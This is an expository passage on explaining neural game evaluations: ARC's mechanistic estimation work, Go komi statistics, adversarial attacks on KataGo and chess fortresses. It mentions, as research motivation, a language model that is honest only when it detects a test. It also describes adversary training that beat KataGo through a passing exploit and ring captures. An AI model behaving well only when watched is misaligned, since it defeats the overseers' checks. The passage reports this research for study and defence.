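Wu and colleagues point out that the general conjecture would allow someone to estimate one chess network's win rate over another without having them play. They call their own results a first glimpse of how this might be done. The results show that sampling is not always the best way to estimate an average, even for calculations with thousands of interacting parts. But they cover only averages over random weights. Random weights make most of the interactions in a wide network small, so the algorithm can ignore them, and there is no reason to expect that in a network that has learned to detect pins and forks. ARC and AIcrowd,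 which runs programming contests, have also launched ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better algorithms, again for random networks.

### Networks that have learned something

The last two rows of the table come from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks. ARC has spent the most time on a family trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC takes an explanation of one of these networks to be a mechanistic estimate of how well it does its task.

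The smallest network in the family that ARC describes has ten parameters and handles lists of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. It answers wrongly about once in 13,000 attempts. Its choice depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions. In four of the regions, checking which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to prove that the network is always right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,048. The network can therefore go wrong only when x₀ and x₁ are almost the same, which happens in about one case in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 13,000. Deriving this error rate takes a handful of calculations, whereas measuring it would take tens of thousands of samples.

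A network with 32 parameters that handles lists of three numbers is right 98.5% of the time. ARC could roughly match sampling on this network by using approximate symmetries to reduce the number of regions it had to check. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network, though it is less certain than with the smaller one.

The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, takes ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. It has too many regions to check one by one, so the researchers looked for neurons with a recognisable role, as interpretability researchers do with Leela. One neuron holds approximately the largest number seen up to two steps earlier, and another holds the amount by which the following number raised that maximum. Others compute the largest number with one item left out. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that scores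 99%, although it needs 22 neurons. But most of the original network's other neurons have dense connections that they could not describe so simply, and their approximations became less accurate as they went on. They could not turn their findings into a good estimate of the network's 95.3% accuracy.

ARC says that a mechanistic estimate as good as sampling for this network would be a major breakthrough. This standard is much stricter than the one used in circuit studies of chess. Under ARC's standard, finding an attention head in Leela that carries information about a future move would be a useful start, but the explanation would be finished only when someone could calculate from such parts how often Leela solves a puzzle. ARC also has a stricter measure of full understanding, based on how much surprise an explanation leaves.

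The early NNUE had more than ten million weights, over 20,000 times as many as the network that ARC could not explain. Christiano's first step for chess avoids this difficulty because random play involves no trained weights, so that step could succeed long before anyone can explain NNUE.

### Whether anyone can find the deduction

Christiano considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Christiano gives less than a 50% chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon in the first place, for instance by training the network. The first hypothesis is enough for the claim that the queen's value has a derivation, but the claim that researchers will soon be able to replace test games with calculation also needs the second.

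David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, gave its ambitious plans about a 0% chance of success. Christiano gives them about 10%. Both estimates are for the whole programme, which includes explaining large AI models trained on data from the world and finishing before AI makes human researchers obsolete. Matolcsi was less sceptical about systems like chess. How often a network's algorithm agrees with the algorithm that defines its task is a mathematical fact, and Matolcsi accepted that a complete explanation could exist in principle, but doubted whether ARC could build a method for finding such explanations. Matolcsi said that a single method that worked for several small networks with different tasks would be extremely impressive, and ARC has not yet produced one.

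Part of the objection was that an explanation-finding method would have to select which facts to explain. A chess network contains countless small regularities, and a method that tried to explain all of them might never reach the important ones. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's newer plan avoids this selection by searching for one explanation, about as large as the network, that covers everything the network has learned. The explanation leaves out details without structure, and the estimator works through as many of those as its computing time allows, as it did with the 1,024 patternless sequences. This plan is clearer than what ARC had before, but it has not yet succeeded on the small trained networks, which are the place to test it.

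Matolcsi also doubted the first bet because of the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places, and the conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it.

The obvious argument even gives the wrong answer. There are 2^400 ways to fill a 20 × 20 table, and two random rows agree in exactly ten places with probability 0.176. The table has 190 pairs of rows. If the pairs were independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices of this size would be 2^400 × 0.176^190, which is less than 10^−22. But mathematicians can construct Hadamard matrices of this size with algebra. So for particular sizes, there is a reason for the surprising result, as ARC would predict. According to Matolcsi,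 nobody had found a simple reason that covers every size. ARC must therefore believe that either the conjecture is false or the reason it holds is still undiscovered.

One such case shows that the principle is hard to test. A long search that finds no reason doesn't refute the principle, because a reason may still be found later. The matching sampling principle is easier to test. If nobody can match sampling for a network with 432 parameters after years of work, that is evidence against ARC's approach, whether or not the wider principle is true.

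Another difficulty comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could learn more from its code, in a reasonable time, than they could by running it. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, analyzing the finished weights could do no better than experiment. ARC proposes to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it appears, before anything can hide it. Nobody scrambles chess networks on purpose, but this approach could mean extra work for chess too. Stockfish's current network learned from a Leela network's scores, so a full record of its training might have to include Leela's training as well.

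### Explanations that nobody can read

Even if ARC succeeds, the result may not satisfy someone who asks why a queen is worth nine pawns. ARC expects the explanation of a network to be in a formal language, and possibly as long and as hard for a person to understand as the network itself. An algorithm would read it and produce estimates. Christiano says such an explanation would definitely not let anyone explain the rules of chess to a human. ARC accepts that its approach, though ambitious and mechanistic, perhaps should not be called interpretability.

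On the view that human concepts explain an evaluation, ARC's estimator does not explain it. The estimator resembles the second network that copies AlphaZero's evaluations, which predicts them well but doesn't help anyone understand them. However, the copy learns from AlphaZero's past evaluations and relies on new positions being similar, while the estimator would have to derive its answer from the rules and the weights. If someone changed the rules so that stalemate counted as a win, the copy would go on producing the old evaluations, but the estimator could calculate how the change affects the same players' results.

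The 262-move win shows that a complete derivation can be of little use to a player, but the explanation of an average may be much shorter. If Christiano is right that an algorithm no more complicated than the rules of chess can estimate the results of random play, people may be able to read that algorithm and see how a queen's moves lead to wins. An explanation of Leela's 109 million parameters, however, could well be accurate but beyond anyone's understanding.

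## Where facts about the game end and facts about the data begin

Every explanation takes something as given. Explanations based on data, human concepts or a network's circuits can all leave unexplained why a queen is worth nine pawns. ARC now wants to derive that value, but it still accepts other averages as premises, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack" in ordinary text. The four views therefore differ on which averages need further explanation.

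This matters to ARC, Christiano has said, because if researchers may treat the value of a queen as a brute fact, they could treat "the model tells the truth" as one too. Suppose a language model gives 10,000 true answers in 10,000 tests. It could be honest, or it could be honest only when it detects a test. Only the reason for its answers distinguishes the two cases, so a rule that lets chess researchers accept a record without explaining it would let safety researchers do the same.

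### Measuring the source and deriving the computation

ARC separates a system from the source of its inputs. Researchers have to count how often people ask a chatbot about homework rather than relationships, because nobody can deduce it. How the chatbot responds to those questions depends on its weights, and researchers should derive it from them.

ARC's simplest example is a Gaussian with a known variance and an unknown mean. A researcher has T samples from it and wants the average of some function f. One method is to average f over the samples. ARC would use the samples only to estimate the mean, and then calculate the average of f over the Gaussian with that mean.

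Go offers a concrete case. Black moves first, and White receives extra points, known as komi, in return. Suppose Black's lead on the board before komi follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and komi is 20 points above the mean lead. Black then wins 2.3% of games. A researcher who has 100 games can estimate this in two ways:

- Counting Black's wins has a typical error of √(0.023 × 0.977/100), or 1.5 percentage points.
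- The average lead in 100 games is typically off by 10/√100 = 1 point, a tenth of a standard deviation. Near komi, a shift of one standard deviation changes the chance of winning at a rate of 0.054, so the calculated chance is off by about 0.1 × 0.054, or 0.5 percentage points.

Both squared errors shrink in proportion to 1/T, but the calculation's is nearly eight times smaller than counting's. This gain depends on knowing the shape of the curve. If very large leads were more common than a bell curve predicts, the calculation would stay wrong however many games the researcher added, while the error from counting would keep shrinking. ARC accepts that its method probably needs some prior assumption about the source.

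ARC trusts samples from the source but not from the model because training has adjusted the model's weights so that the model looks good to people, and quite possibly so that it fools them. Nothing has adjusted the source in that way. ARC makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples, for instance by uploading arranged games to a chess server.

This is a good reason to be careful with samples from a model, but it doesn't show that the queen's value has a derivation short enough to find. ARC has other reasons for believing that such a derivation exists.

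### Komi under perfect play

ARC's distinction is easiest to apply when players choose their moves at random, as in the simulated games that Gelly and Silver average to value a position. If both sides pick each legal move with equal probability, the rules determine the average result exactly. Playing 10,000 random games would measure that average but, in ARC's view, would not explain it. If the players chose their moves by throwing dice, the explanation would need one fact established by measurement, that the dice are fair.

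Komi is a harder case, because people have set it from human results, estimated it from self-play and, on small boards, calculated it exactly. Under perfect play, the right komi is the number of points by which Black would otherwise win. *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards* (van der Werf and Winands, 2009) proved this number for boards of up to 30 intersections. On the 5×6 board, the program showed that Black wins if komi is just below 4 and White wins if it is just above 4. Proving the Black win took four and a half days and visited 214 billion positions, including repeats. The program also exposed several errors in published solutions.

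For larger boards the best estimates come from the KataGo project's opening books, which are large collections of analysed opening moves.

| Board | Komi under perfect play, Chinese rules | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 9 | Proved |
| 4 × 4 | 2 | Proved |
| 5 × 5 | 25 | Proved |
| 5 × 6 | 4 | Proved |
| 7 × 7 | 9 | Estimated |
| 8 × 8 | 10 | Estimated |
| 9 × 9 | 7 | Estimated, with less confidence |

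On a 5 × 5 board, Black takes every point, but on 6 × 6 Black's lead is only 4 points. KataGo's author, who writes as lightvector, suggested that Black does better on small boards with an odd number of lines because the central point is a uniquely effective first move, whereas on an even board White can split the centre. This explanation fits the boards from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7, but not 8 × 8, where Black's lead is larger than on 7 × 7 or 9 × 9.

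The KataGo project's researchers say that they have not rigorously solved 7 × 7 Go, though they suspect that most of their preferred lines are optimal. The main lines barely changed in the first five to seven moves even when the book grew to 50 times its earlier size. That is good evidence, but it assumes that unsearched lines resemble the searched ones. On 8 × 8, further search did overturn the evaluation of several important variations. The winning margins of 25 points on 5 × 5 and 9 points on 7 × 7 are therefore both facts about the rules, but only the 25-point margin has been proved.

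### Komi in self-play

Nobody knows the perfect komi for a full board. In *AI opinions on "fairest" komi by board size*, lightvector (2020) instead looked for the komi at which KataGo estimates that each side has an even chance of winning. According to lightvector, KataGo's estimated win rates closely reflect the results of its training games against itself.

| Board and rules | Black's chance at komi 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 7.5 |
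|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9, Japanese | 70% | 48% | 26% | 17% | 13% |
| 19 × 19, Japanese | 56% | 52% | 49% | 45% | 42% |
| 19 × 19, Chinese | 55% | 56% | 56% | 49% | 41% |

The Chinese figures hardly change between 5.5 and 6.5 because Chinese rules count every point on the board that a player occupies or surrounds. A full board has 361 points, so the difference between the two sides is almost always odd, and a lead of exactly 6 is very rare.

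The fairest komi on a full board is about 6.5 under Japanese rules and 7 under Chinese rules. The perfect komi cannot be 6.5, because perfect play leads to a whole number of points. lightvector interprets the 6.5 as uncertainty about whether the perfect komi is 6 or 7. Raising komi from 6 to 6.5 lowers Black's win rate by 22 percentage points on the small board but only 3 on the full board, where games are longer and their results more variable.

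KataGo also helps choose the komi of its own training games. *AI Training* describes how the program sets komi to the value it currently estimates to be fairest, varies it at random, and uses the results to correct the estimate. This loop consists of rules, code, weights and random numbers, so by ARC's standard the resulting 6.5 must be derived. So far it has only been measured.

Self-play results from Leela Zero, an older Go program, show how treating a self-play average as a fact about the game can go wrong. In *AI komi*, ez4u (2019) counted the results of 17.7 million games that Leela Zero played against itself under Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5. Black won more than two thirds of the first million, which began with random play. In the second million, White won slightly more often than Black, and White's share of wins later grew.

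Someone who had seen only the first million games might have concluded that a komi of 7.5 was much too small. In reply to ez4u, lightvector suggested a cause inside the program. Two passes in a row end the game, and White wins on an almost empty board because of komi. White may therefore have learned to pass early, in case Black passed too. Once Black stopped doing so, White was just giving away moves. lightvector was writing from memory and warned that the details might be wrong. But if the account is roughly right, the average had a further cause that had little to do with the advantage of moving first.

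### Komi in games between people

Go associations set komi from the results of professional games. Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2002* (2002), from the Japanese Go association, reports a survey of about 15,000 games played between 1996 and 2001, when komi was 5.5. Black won 51.86% of them, and chance alone would typically move that figure by only 0.4 of a percentage point. The association's directors voted to raise komi to 6.5. China had switched from 5.5 to 7.5 that spring, since 6.5 would have made almost no difference under its rules.

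Later Japanese figures come from John F. in *Current statistics?* (2006), sorin in *The size of komi*, and *2020 statscast for Japan* (2021). The Chinese figures come from *Komi and winrate statistics* (2025).

| Professional games | Komi | Number of games | Black's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1996–2001 | 5.5 | About 15,000 | 51.86% |
| Japan, survey of September 2005 | 6.5 | 1,042 | 50.51% |
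| Japan, 2018 | 6.5 | 4,208 | 49.52% |
| Japan, 2020 | 6.5 | 3,527 | 50.3% |
| China, 2021 | 7.5 | Not given | 49.1% |
| China, 2024 | 7.5 | Not given | 53.4% |

With a komi of 7.5 under Chinese rules, KataGo gives Black a 41% chance of winning, but Black won 53.4% of the Chinese games in 2024. The rules and komi are the same, so the 12-point gap must come from the players. The average also depends on which professionals are counted. In China's top league that year, Black won only 48.09% of 576 games, and the higher overall figure came almost entirely from lower leagues. *Komi and winrate statistics* suggests that professionals who train with AI have become better at playing Black, but does not test this.

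Nobody can derive such figures from the rules, so on ARC's account they are legitimate premises. Researchers can still deduce one figure from measurements of another. In the thread to which ez4u contributed, Bill Spight reported that Black's median lead in Japanese professional games from the 1970s was 6.5 points, both at a komi of 4.5 and at 5.5. If a small change in komi doesn't affect the players' leads, a researcher can calculate from those leads that 6.5 is fair, without any games at that komi. At least one player behaved as this calculation assumes. After the first games with the new komi, Honda Kunihisa told Nihon Ki-in that he hadn't thought about it, and hadn't changed his play after the earlier increase from 4.5 to 5.5 either.

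Measurements of human games can also mislead. In the same thread, a user called xela examined 50,988 amateur games from an online server and found that White typically won by 9.5 points after a komi of 6.5. That figure was accurate, but much of the margin came from how the server paired its players. Another user noticed that White was the stronger player much more often than Black. Among comparable games between players of equal rank, White's median lead was only 1.5 points. A third user said that the server had been giving White to the stronger player in tournaments, and that its managers had lowered komi on the 9 × 9 board because White was winning too often.

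### Whether the line depends on what we know

Human moves have causes too. With a complete description of every professional's brain and everything that affected it, someone could calculate Black's 51.86%. ARC's standard would then require a derivation of that figure.

The reverse could happen with AlphaZero. If its code and weights disappeared and only its games survived, the queen's value of 9.5 pawns would be a pattern in data from an unknown source, and a researcher could take it as given, even though the games hadn't changed. Whether an average counts as an empirical regularity therefore depends partly on what description we have of its source.

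This is not a serious problem for ARC's purposes, because developers have the weights of the models they want to check. They cannot decline to explain a model's honesty on the grounds that its source is unknown. But it does weaken the idea that some facts are inherently brute. Calling Black's win rate a premise means only that we lack a usable description of the players, and better descriptions would change which facts count as premises.

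Many systems also fall on both sides. A value network trained on human games learns from examples made by people, but uses computation to turn them into evaluations. Matolcsi raised a similar difficulty about AI models that use the internet or run programs, because an explanation of why such a model succeeds has to include facts about those tools. ARC had said that the explanation need only contain as much information as the model does. Matolcsi replied that this might explain why the model predicts that it will succeed, rather than why it succeeds.

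In 2026, Christiano proposed including facts about the environment as premises, such as the fact that a calculator returns the right result for any input. Researchers would learn these facts by checking predictions against what happens, then derive the model's success from them.

### How simple a premise has to be

A fact that everyone agrees comes from the data may still have a deeper explanation. Matolcsi gives the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. If a method for finding explanations gets credit for linking these facts, it may use its whole budget on physics the model never learned. If it gets no such credit, it needs some other basis for rejecting "the model behaves well" as one more separate fact.

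Christiano replies that ARC doesn't need a sharp line, because it can prefer simpler premises. The premise that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model's weights. Treating good behaviour as a fact about the data would require assuming that questions arise at random, except that any this particular model would answer badly are left out. That premise is about as complicated as the model, since it has to describe what the model would do. The equivalent in chess would be to explain AlphaZero's accuracy by assuming that its games contain only positions it evaluates well, an assumption that would have to include a copy of AlphaZero.

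Christiano gives no formula for this preference, but statisticians have one, known as minimum description length. A premise is worth including if it shortens the description of the data by more bits than it takes to state. Listing the winners of n games takes n bits if each side is equally likely to win. If Black's share of the wins is p, using that fact saves

n · [1 + p·log₂p + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)] bits,

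and stating p precisely enough costs about ½·log₂n. For the 15,000 Japanese games with p = 0.5186, the saving is 15 bits and the cost about 7, so Black's advantage is worth including. For the 1,042 games with p = 0.5051, the saving is less than 0.1 of a bit and the cost is 5. Here the better premise is simply that the two sides are equally likely to win.

The same calculation would apply to gravity. A statement of the law, with everything needed to apply it, is probably longer than two short facts about apples and the Moon. Including the law would shorten the full description only if the data covered many more falling objects and orbits. An explanation of a model that has learned only the two facts can therefore state them separately.

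Part of Matolcsi's objection remains, because a measure of simplicity can rank two explanations but can't determine how much effort to spend looking for a shorter one. Christiano acknowledges that ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to include, and wants them to be roughly those that the model has learned. ARC would look for these facts using the same kinds of flexible representation that machine learning uses, judged by how well they predict. He is fairly confident that this can work, but it is not ARC's main focus. He expects to test it only after ARC can explain networks whose inputs are entirely computational.

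## Whether an explanation predicts where the evaluation fails

A learned evaluation can be accurate on average over many games and still badly misjudge a rare kind of position. The four views differ on whether an explanation of the evaluation has to predict where this happens. Most of the evidence comes from Go, where researchers found positions that KataGo, a program much stronger than any human, evaluates almost exactly backwards.

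### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. They could feed any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but they did not use its weights. The adversary started with random weights, played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. As the adversary improved, the researchers switched to later versions of KataGo and then let KataGo search further.

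Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by exploiting the scoring rules. KataGo would surround a large area that still contained a few enemy stones, and then pass. The adversary would also pass, which ended the game, and the rules KataGo had trained on give no points for an area with enemy stones in it. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

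They trained another adversary against the modified program, and this one found a deeper weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary builds a group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then captures the ring. The table shows how often this worked. Visits are the positions KataGo's search examines before each move.

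| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. The last two figures have a standard error of about six percentage points, but more search clearly reduces KataGo's losses without eliminating them. The adversary plays badly enough that human amateurs beat it.

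For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's value output put its chance of winning above 99%. That estimate often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from records of the adversary's games. Without computer help, Pelrine then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Ordinary play is much less effective. According to Now Finance's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, but with a two-stone handicap in Shin's favour.

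### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions with such rings, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested whether this defence and two others would stop adversaries trained to beat them.

For the second defence, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, so KataGo faced a new version of the attack each time. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional layer calculates each point's numbers only from nearby points, while a transformer layer can combine information from anywhere on the board. David Wu, KataGo's creator, had suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe,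 which might fail for large groups.

| Defence | Against earlier adversaries | Losses to a new adversary at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Training games that start with rings | Original adversary stopped winning | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a few percent of games | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Lost 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% |

The three new adversaries in the last column all capture rings, and differ mainly in the ring's size and position and the stones inside it. People find these differences minor and each version equally easy to defend against, but what KataGo's network learned about one version did not carry over reliably to the next.

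One adversary exploited a different weakness, leading the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones as if it could take one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions made the recapture illegal, and the adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo's network has an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule, so it had the information it needed. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's collection of games, also includes a win by Pelrine against this version, though KataGo used only one visit per move in that game.

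The transformer result shows that convolutions are not necessary for the weakness. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, had also blamed convolutions. The commenter accepted this result but noted that the attack on the transformer looked distinctly different. Network design may still matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On positions from 24 of the adversary's games, this network reduced the attack's average success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%.

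Tseng and colleagues suspect that the program misjudges rings because it learned through self-play. If its opponent always evaluates positions the same way, it may never have to correct the error. Other self-play programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, have the same weakness.

### KataGo in 2026

David Wu says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (March 2026) that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because its developers added many examples by hand. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because the size of the ring, the space inside it and the number of groups involved can combine in too many ways for examples to cover them all.

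Wu illustrates the difficulty with a rule of thumb about eyes, the empty points that a group surrounds. A group with two eyes is safe because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. An eye is false if the opponent can capture some of the stones around it separately, which is usually possible when the opponent holds two or more of the eye's four diagonal points. The rule fails for a two-headed dragon, a group that loops back on itself so that each part touches two false eyes. The opponent cannot capture any part separately, so the whole group survives.

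Wu's example shows how a rule that works for ordinary groups can fail for loops. It does not fully explain KataGo's losses, because the rule wrongly classifies a safe loop as dead, whereas KataGo's network rated a loop as safe when it was about to die. Wu says people are still not entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

In the summer of 2026, KataGo released networks based on transformers. In *Transformers are here*, AI Sensei, which sells KataGo analysis, reports that they misread complicated fights less often, but gives no results for rings. The networks are stronger than the transformer built by Tseng and colleagues, who left open whether a much deeper one would solve the problem. Their result is still a good reason not to assume that the new design has solved it.

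### Fortresses in chess

A chess fortress is a position in which one player has enough extra material to win most games but cannot make progress. In a simple example, White has a king, a pawn on the h-file and a bishop that moves on light squares. Black has only a king, which is on h8, where the pawn would promote. That square is dark, so the bishop can never attack it. White can leave Black without a legal move, which is a draw by stalemate, but cannot drive the king away.

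By the usual count, White is four pawns ahead. The curve that Gupta and colleagues use converts this lead to an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−4/4)) = 0.91, but the correct score is 0.50.

White would win with a dark-squared bishop. Suppose a program's only input is the material, and half of its training games with these pieces are wins with the right bishop and half are draws with the wrong one. It will learn an average score of (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, which is wrong for both bishops.

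A modern network receives the square of every piece, so it can learn to tell the two bishops apart. Other fortresses depend on the whole board. If the pawns are locked together from one edge to the other and White cannot break through by sacrificing a piece, an extra rook may be useless. But an extra rook wins so many other games that training on them strongly pushes the network to give White a high score, with few examples to correct it.

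Search often fails to fix the error. Minimax returns the evaluation of a position at the end of some line, and every line in a fortress leads to another position where White has an extra rook and cannot use it. The score after 40 moves of search can therefore be about the same as after 10. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but a search may not reach that far, and White can delay the draw by moving a spare pawn. Stockfish's code gradually reduces its score as moves without a capture or a pawn move accumulate, which helps only once the players have begun to shuffle their pieces.

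More training positions will not necessarily help either. The networks in Stockfish learn from Leela's scores, so if Leela's network wrongly scores a fortress as a win, a Stockfish network that matches those scores more closely would repeat the mistake.

Yet a fortress can have a short proof. It is enough to find a set of positions such that

- Black is not checkmated in any of them;
- whatever White plays, the game is drawn or Black has a reply that leads back into the set.

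Black can then hold out for ever. In the corner example, the argument depends only on the area around h8 and the colour of the bishop's squares. A fortress is therefore very different from the 262-move win, where the only known reason is an exhaustive check of the alternatives.

### What each view could have predicted

KataGo's training recipe gave reason to expect no such weakness. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably arrive at a strategy no opponent can exploit. They also expected ordinary self-play to have already found any weakness that was easy to discover. Knowing that rings were rare in the training games would have helped only a little in predicting the weakness, because most late-game positions are new to the network and it evaluates the great majority of them well.

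The training data became more useful once researchers knew what to look for. If a shortage of examples caused the mistakes, adding examples should correct them, and it mostly did. But new adversaries still succeeded after nine rounds of training against rings, so the number of examples is probably not the only cause. How the network generalises from them also matters.

Go players could have used human concepts to find the right test, since they knew that loops break the usual rule about eyes. But KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. The explanation that KataGo evaluates positions well because it can tell which groups are safe would have been right about most positions, but not those with loops.

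Pelrine later used the concept of a ring to create new failures in KataGo and Leela Zero, and other players did the same against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Someone with only a list of the positions that KataGo had misjudged could not have done this. The concept is very useful for predicting when a network will misjudge rings, but it explains little about why. The concept of a fortress both predicts the error and explains it, because the reason White cannot make progress is also the reason the material count is misleading.

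The design of a network can suggest a weakness before anyone plays a game. KataGo's *Extra Networks* warns that a six-block network may be unusually weak with very large groups, because it has too few layers to perceive the whole board. If each block has two convolutional layers and each layer passes information one point further, six blocks pass it 12 points, but opposite edges of a 19×19 board are 18 points apart. KataGo's networks also have layers that summarise the whole board, though a summary may not reveal the shape of a group. People used similar reasoning to blame convolutions for the misjudged rings, but the transformer had the same weakness.

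Wang and colleagues found a more specific clue by comparing KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, which completed a ring in one and broke it in the other. The activity was fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels (sets of numbers, one for each point on the board) differed strongly. Training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way.

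This comparison shows where to look for the cause, but it does not establish that those channels produce the wrong evaluation, which activation patching could test. The researchers also chose the two positions because they already knew about rings, so the finding did not predict the failure.

The view that everything fixed by the rules can be derived could not predict KataGo's failures in advance, because nobody can derive KataGo's evaluations. If ARC had the estimator it wants, researchers could use it to estimate how often KataGo would beat the adversary, and the estimate should be low. It would not come with a description of the flaw, such as "KataGo misjudges rings". Christiano expects this kind of explanation to reveal a problem only through a change in the estimated chance of success.

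Researchers would also have to ask about the right opponent or positions. ARC's matching sampling principle allows large errors in rare positions, so a mechanistic estimate could be wrong for every ring and still meet the standard. To predict the failure, researchers would need to search for positions where the estimate is unusually low, or include adversaries among the cases from the start.

### Whether this changes the question

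One could reply that KataGo's evaluations are still accurate on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one self-play game in 100,000 depends on a ring, and that KataGo gives the losing side a 99% chance of winning that game. The squared error in that game is 0.99², or about 0.98, but it adds only about 0.00001 to the average squared error, so training would do little to correct it. Someone who tested the network on 10,000 new self-play games would have about a 90% chance (0.99999^10,000) of seeing no games that depend on a ring.

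That person would still be right about how accurate KataGo is in self-play. Its average accuracy is different in games against the adversary, and anyone who wants to know that average should sample those games. On this argument, asking an explanation to cover both kinds of game changes the question.

The argument works well for piece values. The queen's value of 9.5 pawns summarises AlphaZero's games, and a locked position in which a queen is useless does not make the summary wrong. The argument works less well for the evaluation of a position during a game. KataGo uses that evaluation to choose its moves against any opponent, and the opponent chooses half the moves in the game. An opponent who knows of a rare mistake can steer towards it, as the adversary did in more than 95% of its games at 4,096 visits. A sample of KataGo's games taken before 2022 could not have included this adversary,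 because it did not yet exist.

An average also doesn't show where it stops applying. White usually wins with an extra bishop and pawn, but a player can identify the exceptions by knowing that the bishop has to drive the king out of the corner, which a bishop on the wrong colour cannot do.

One can therefore reasonably explain an average without predicting its exceptions. But someone who claims to know why a network's evaluations are accurate should be able to say what the accuracy depends on, and so where it is likely to fail. KataGo's record of games, however long, did not meet this standard before the adversary appeared.

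### Predicting failures before they happen

An experiment could compare the views if researchers had to write down their predictions before anyone looked for the failures. Chess endings would be a good subject because tablebases give the correct result of every position with up to seven pieces. Researchers would train a new evaluation network without using a tablebase, and then give several groups the same amount of computation to find its weaknesses:

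- one group gets the training recipe and the training positions;
- another consists of strong players who can use probes for human concepts;
- another can run the network, trace its circuits and change its internal activity;
- another gets only the weights and the rules, and has to deduce its predictions without running the network on sample positions;
- a comparison group runs the network on many random positions and looks for suspicious scores.

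Each group would predict which kinds of ending the network evaluates worst and estimate the size of the error. The organisers would check the predictions against the tablebase. They would have to penalise vague answers, because a prediction that the network will fail in "unusual positions" would cover almost any mistake. A group would also get little credit for listing fortresses that every strong player already knows.

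The comparison group matters most because, if it found as many errors as the others, their explanations would have added nothing to ordinary testing. If the group with only the weights did better, that would be strong evidence that failures can be derived from the weights. ARC has already derived them for its ten-parameter network, which can go wrong only when its two inputs are almost equal. Nobody has done anything similar for a chess or Go network.

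No tablebase covers a full Go board, so the organisers would have to train new adversaries after collecting the predictions and check whether any group had predicted the winning methods. KataGo's transformer networks would be natural subjects. Predictions could be useful even if they missed some failures. In the nine rounds of training that Tseng and colleagues ran, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them, so an explanation that only narrowed the search could save most of the computation.

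## How much an explanation may leave unexplained

An explanation can predict a network's failures and still take some of the network's numbers as given. The four views disagree about how much an explanation may take as given. Philosophers of science were debating the same question decades before anyone trained a network to play chess.

To compare their standards, suppose a network adds 9.5 pawns to a side's score for each queen, and training set this number to fit the results of AlphaZero's games. Someone may ask why the network stores 9.5, or why 9.5 fits the games.

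### Showing that a result was to be expected

The philosopher Carl Hempel held that an explanation is an argument whose conclusion is the fact to be explained. If one of the premises is a strict law, the conclusion follows with certainty. Hempel (1968), in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, discusses arguments that rely on a statistical law instead:

- the probability that an F is a G is r;
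- this case is an F;
- so this case is a G, with probability r.

For Hempel, a statistical argument explains a result only if the result's probability given the premises is close to 1, because an explanation has to show that the result was to be expected. If players with an extra queen win 95% of their games, that rate and White's extra queen would together explain why White won a particular game.

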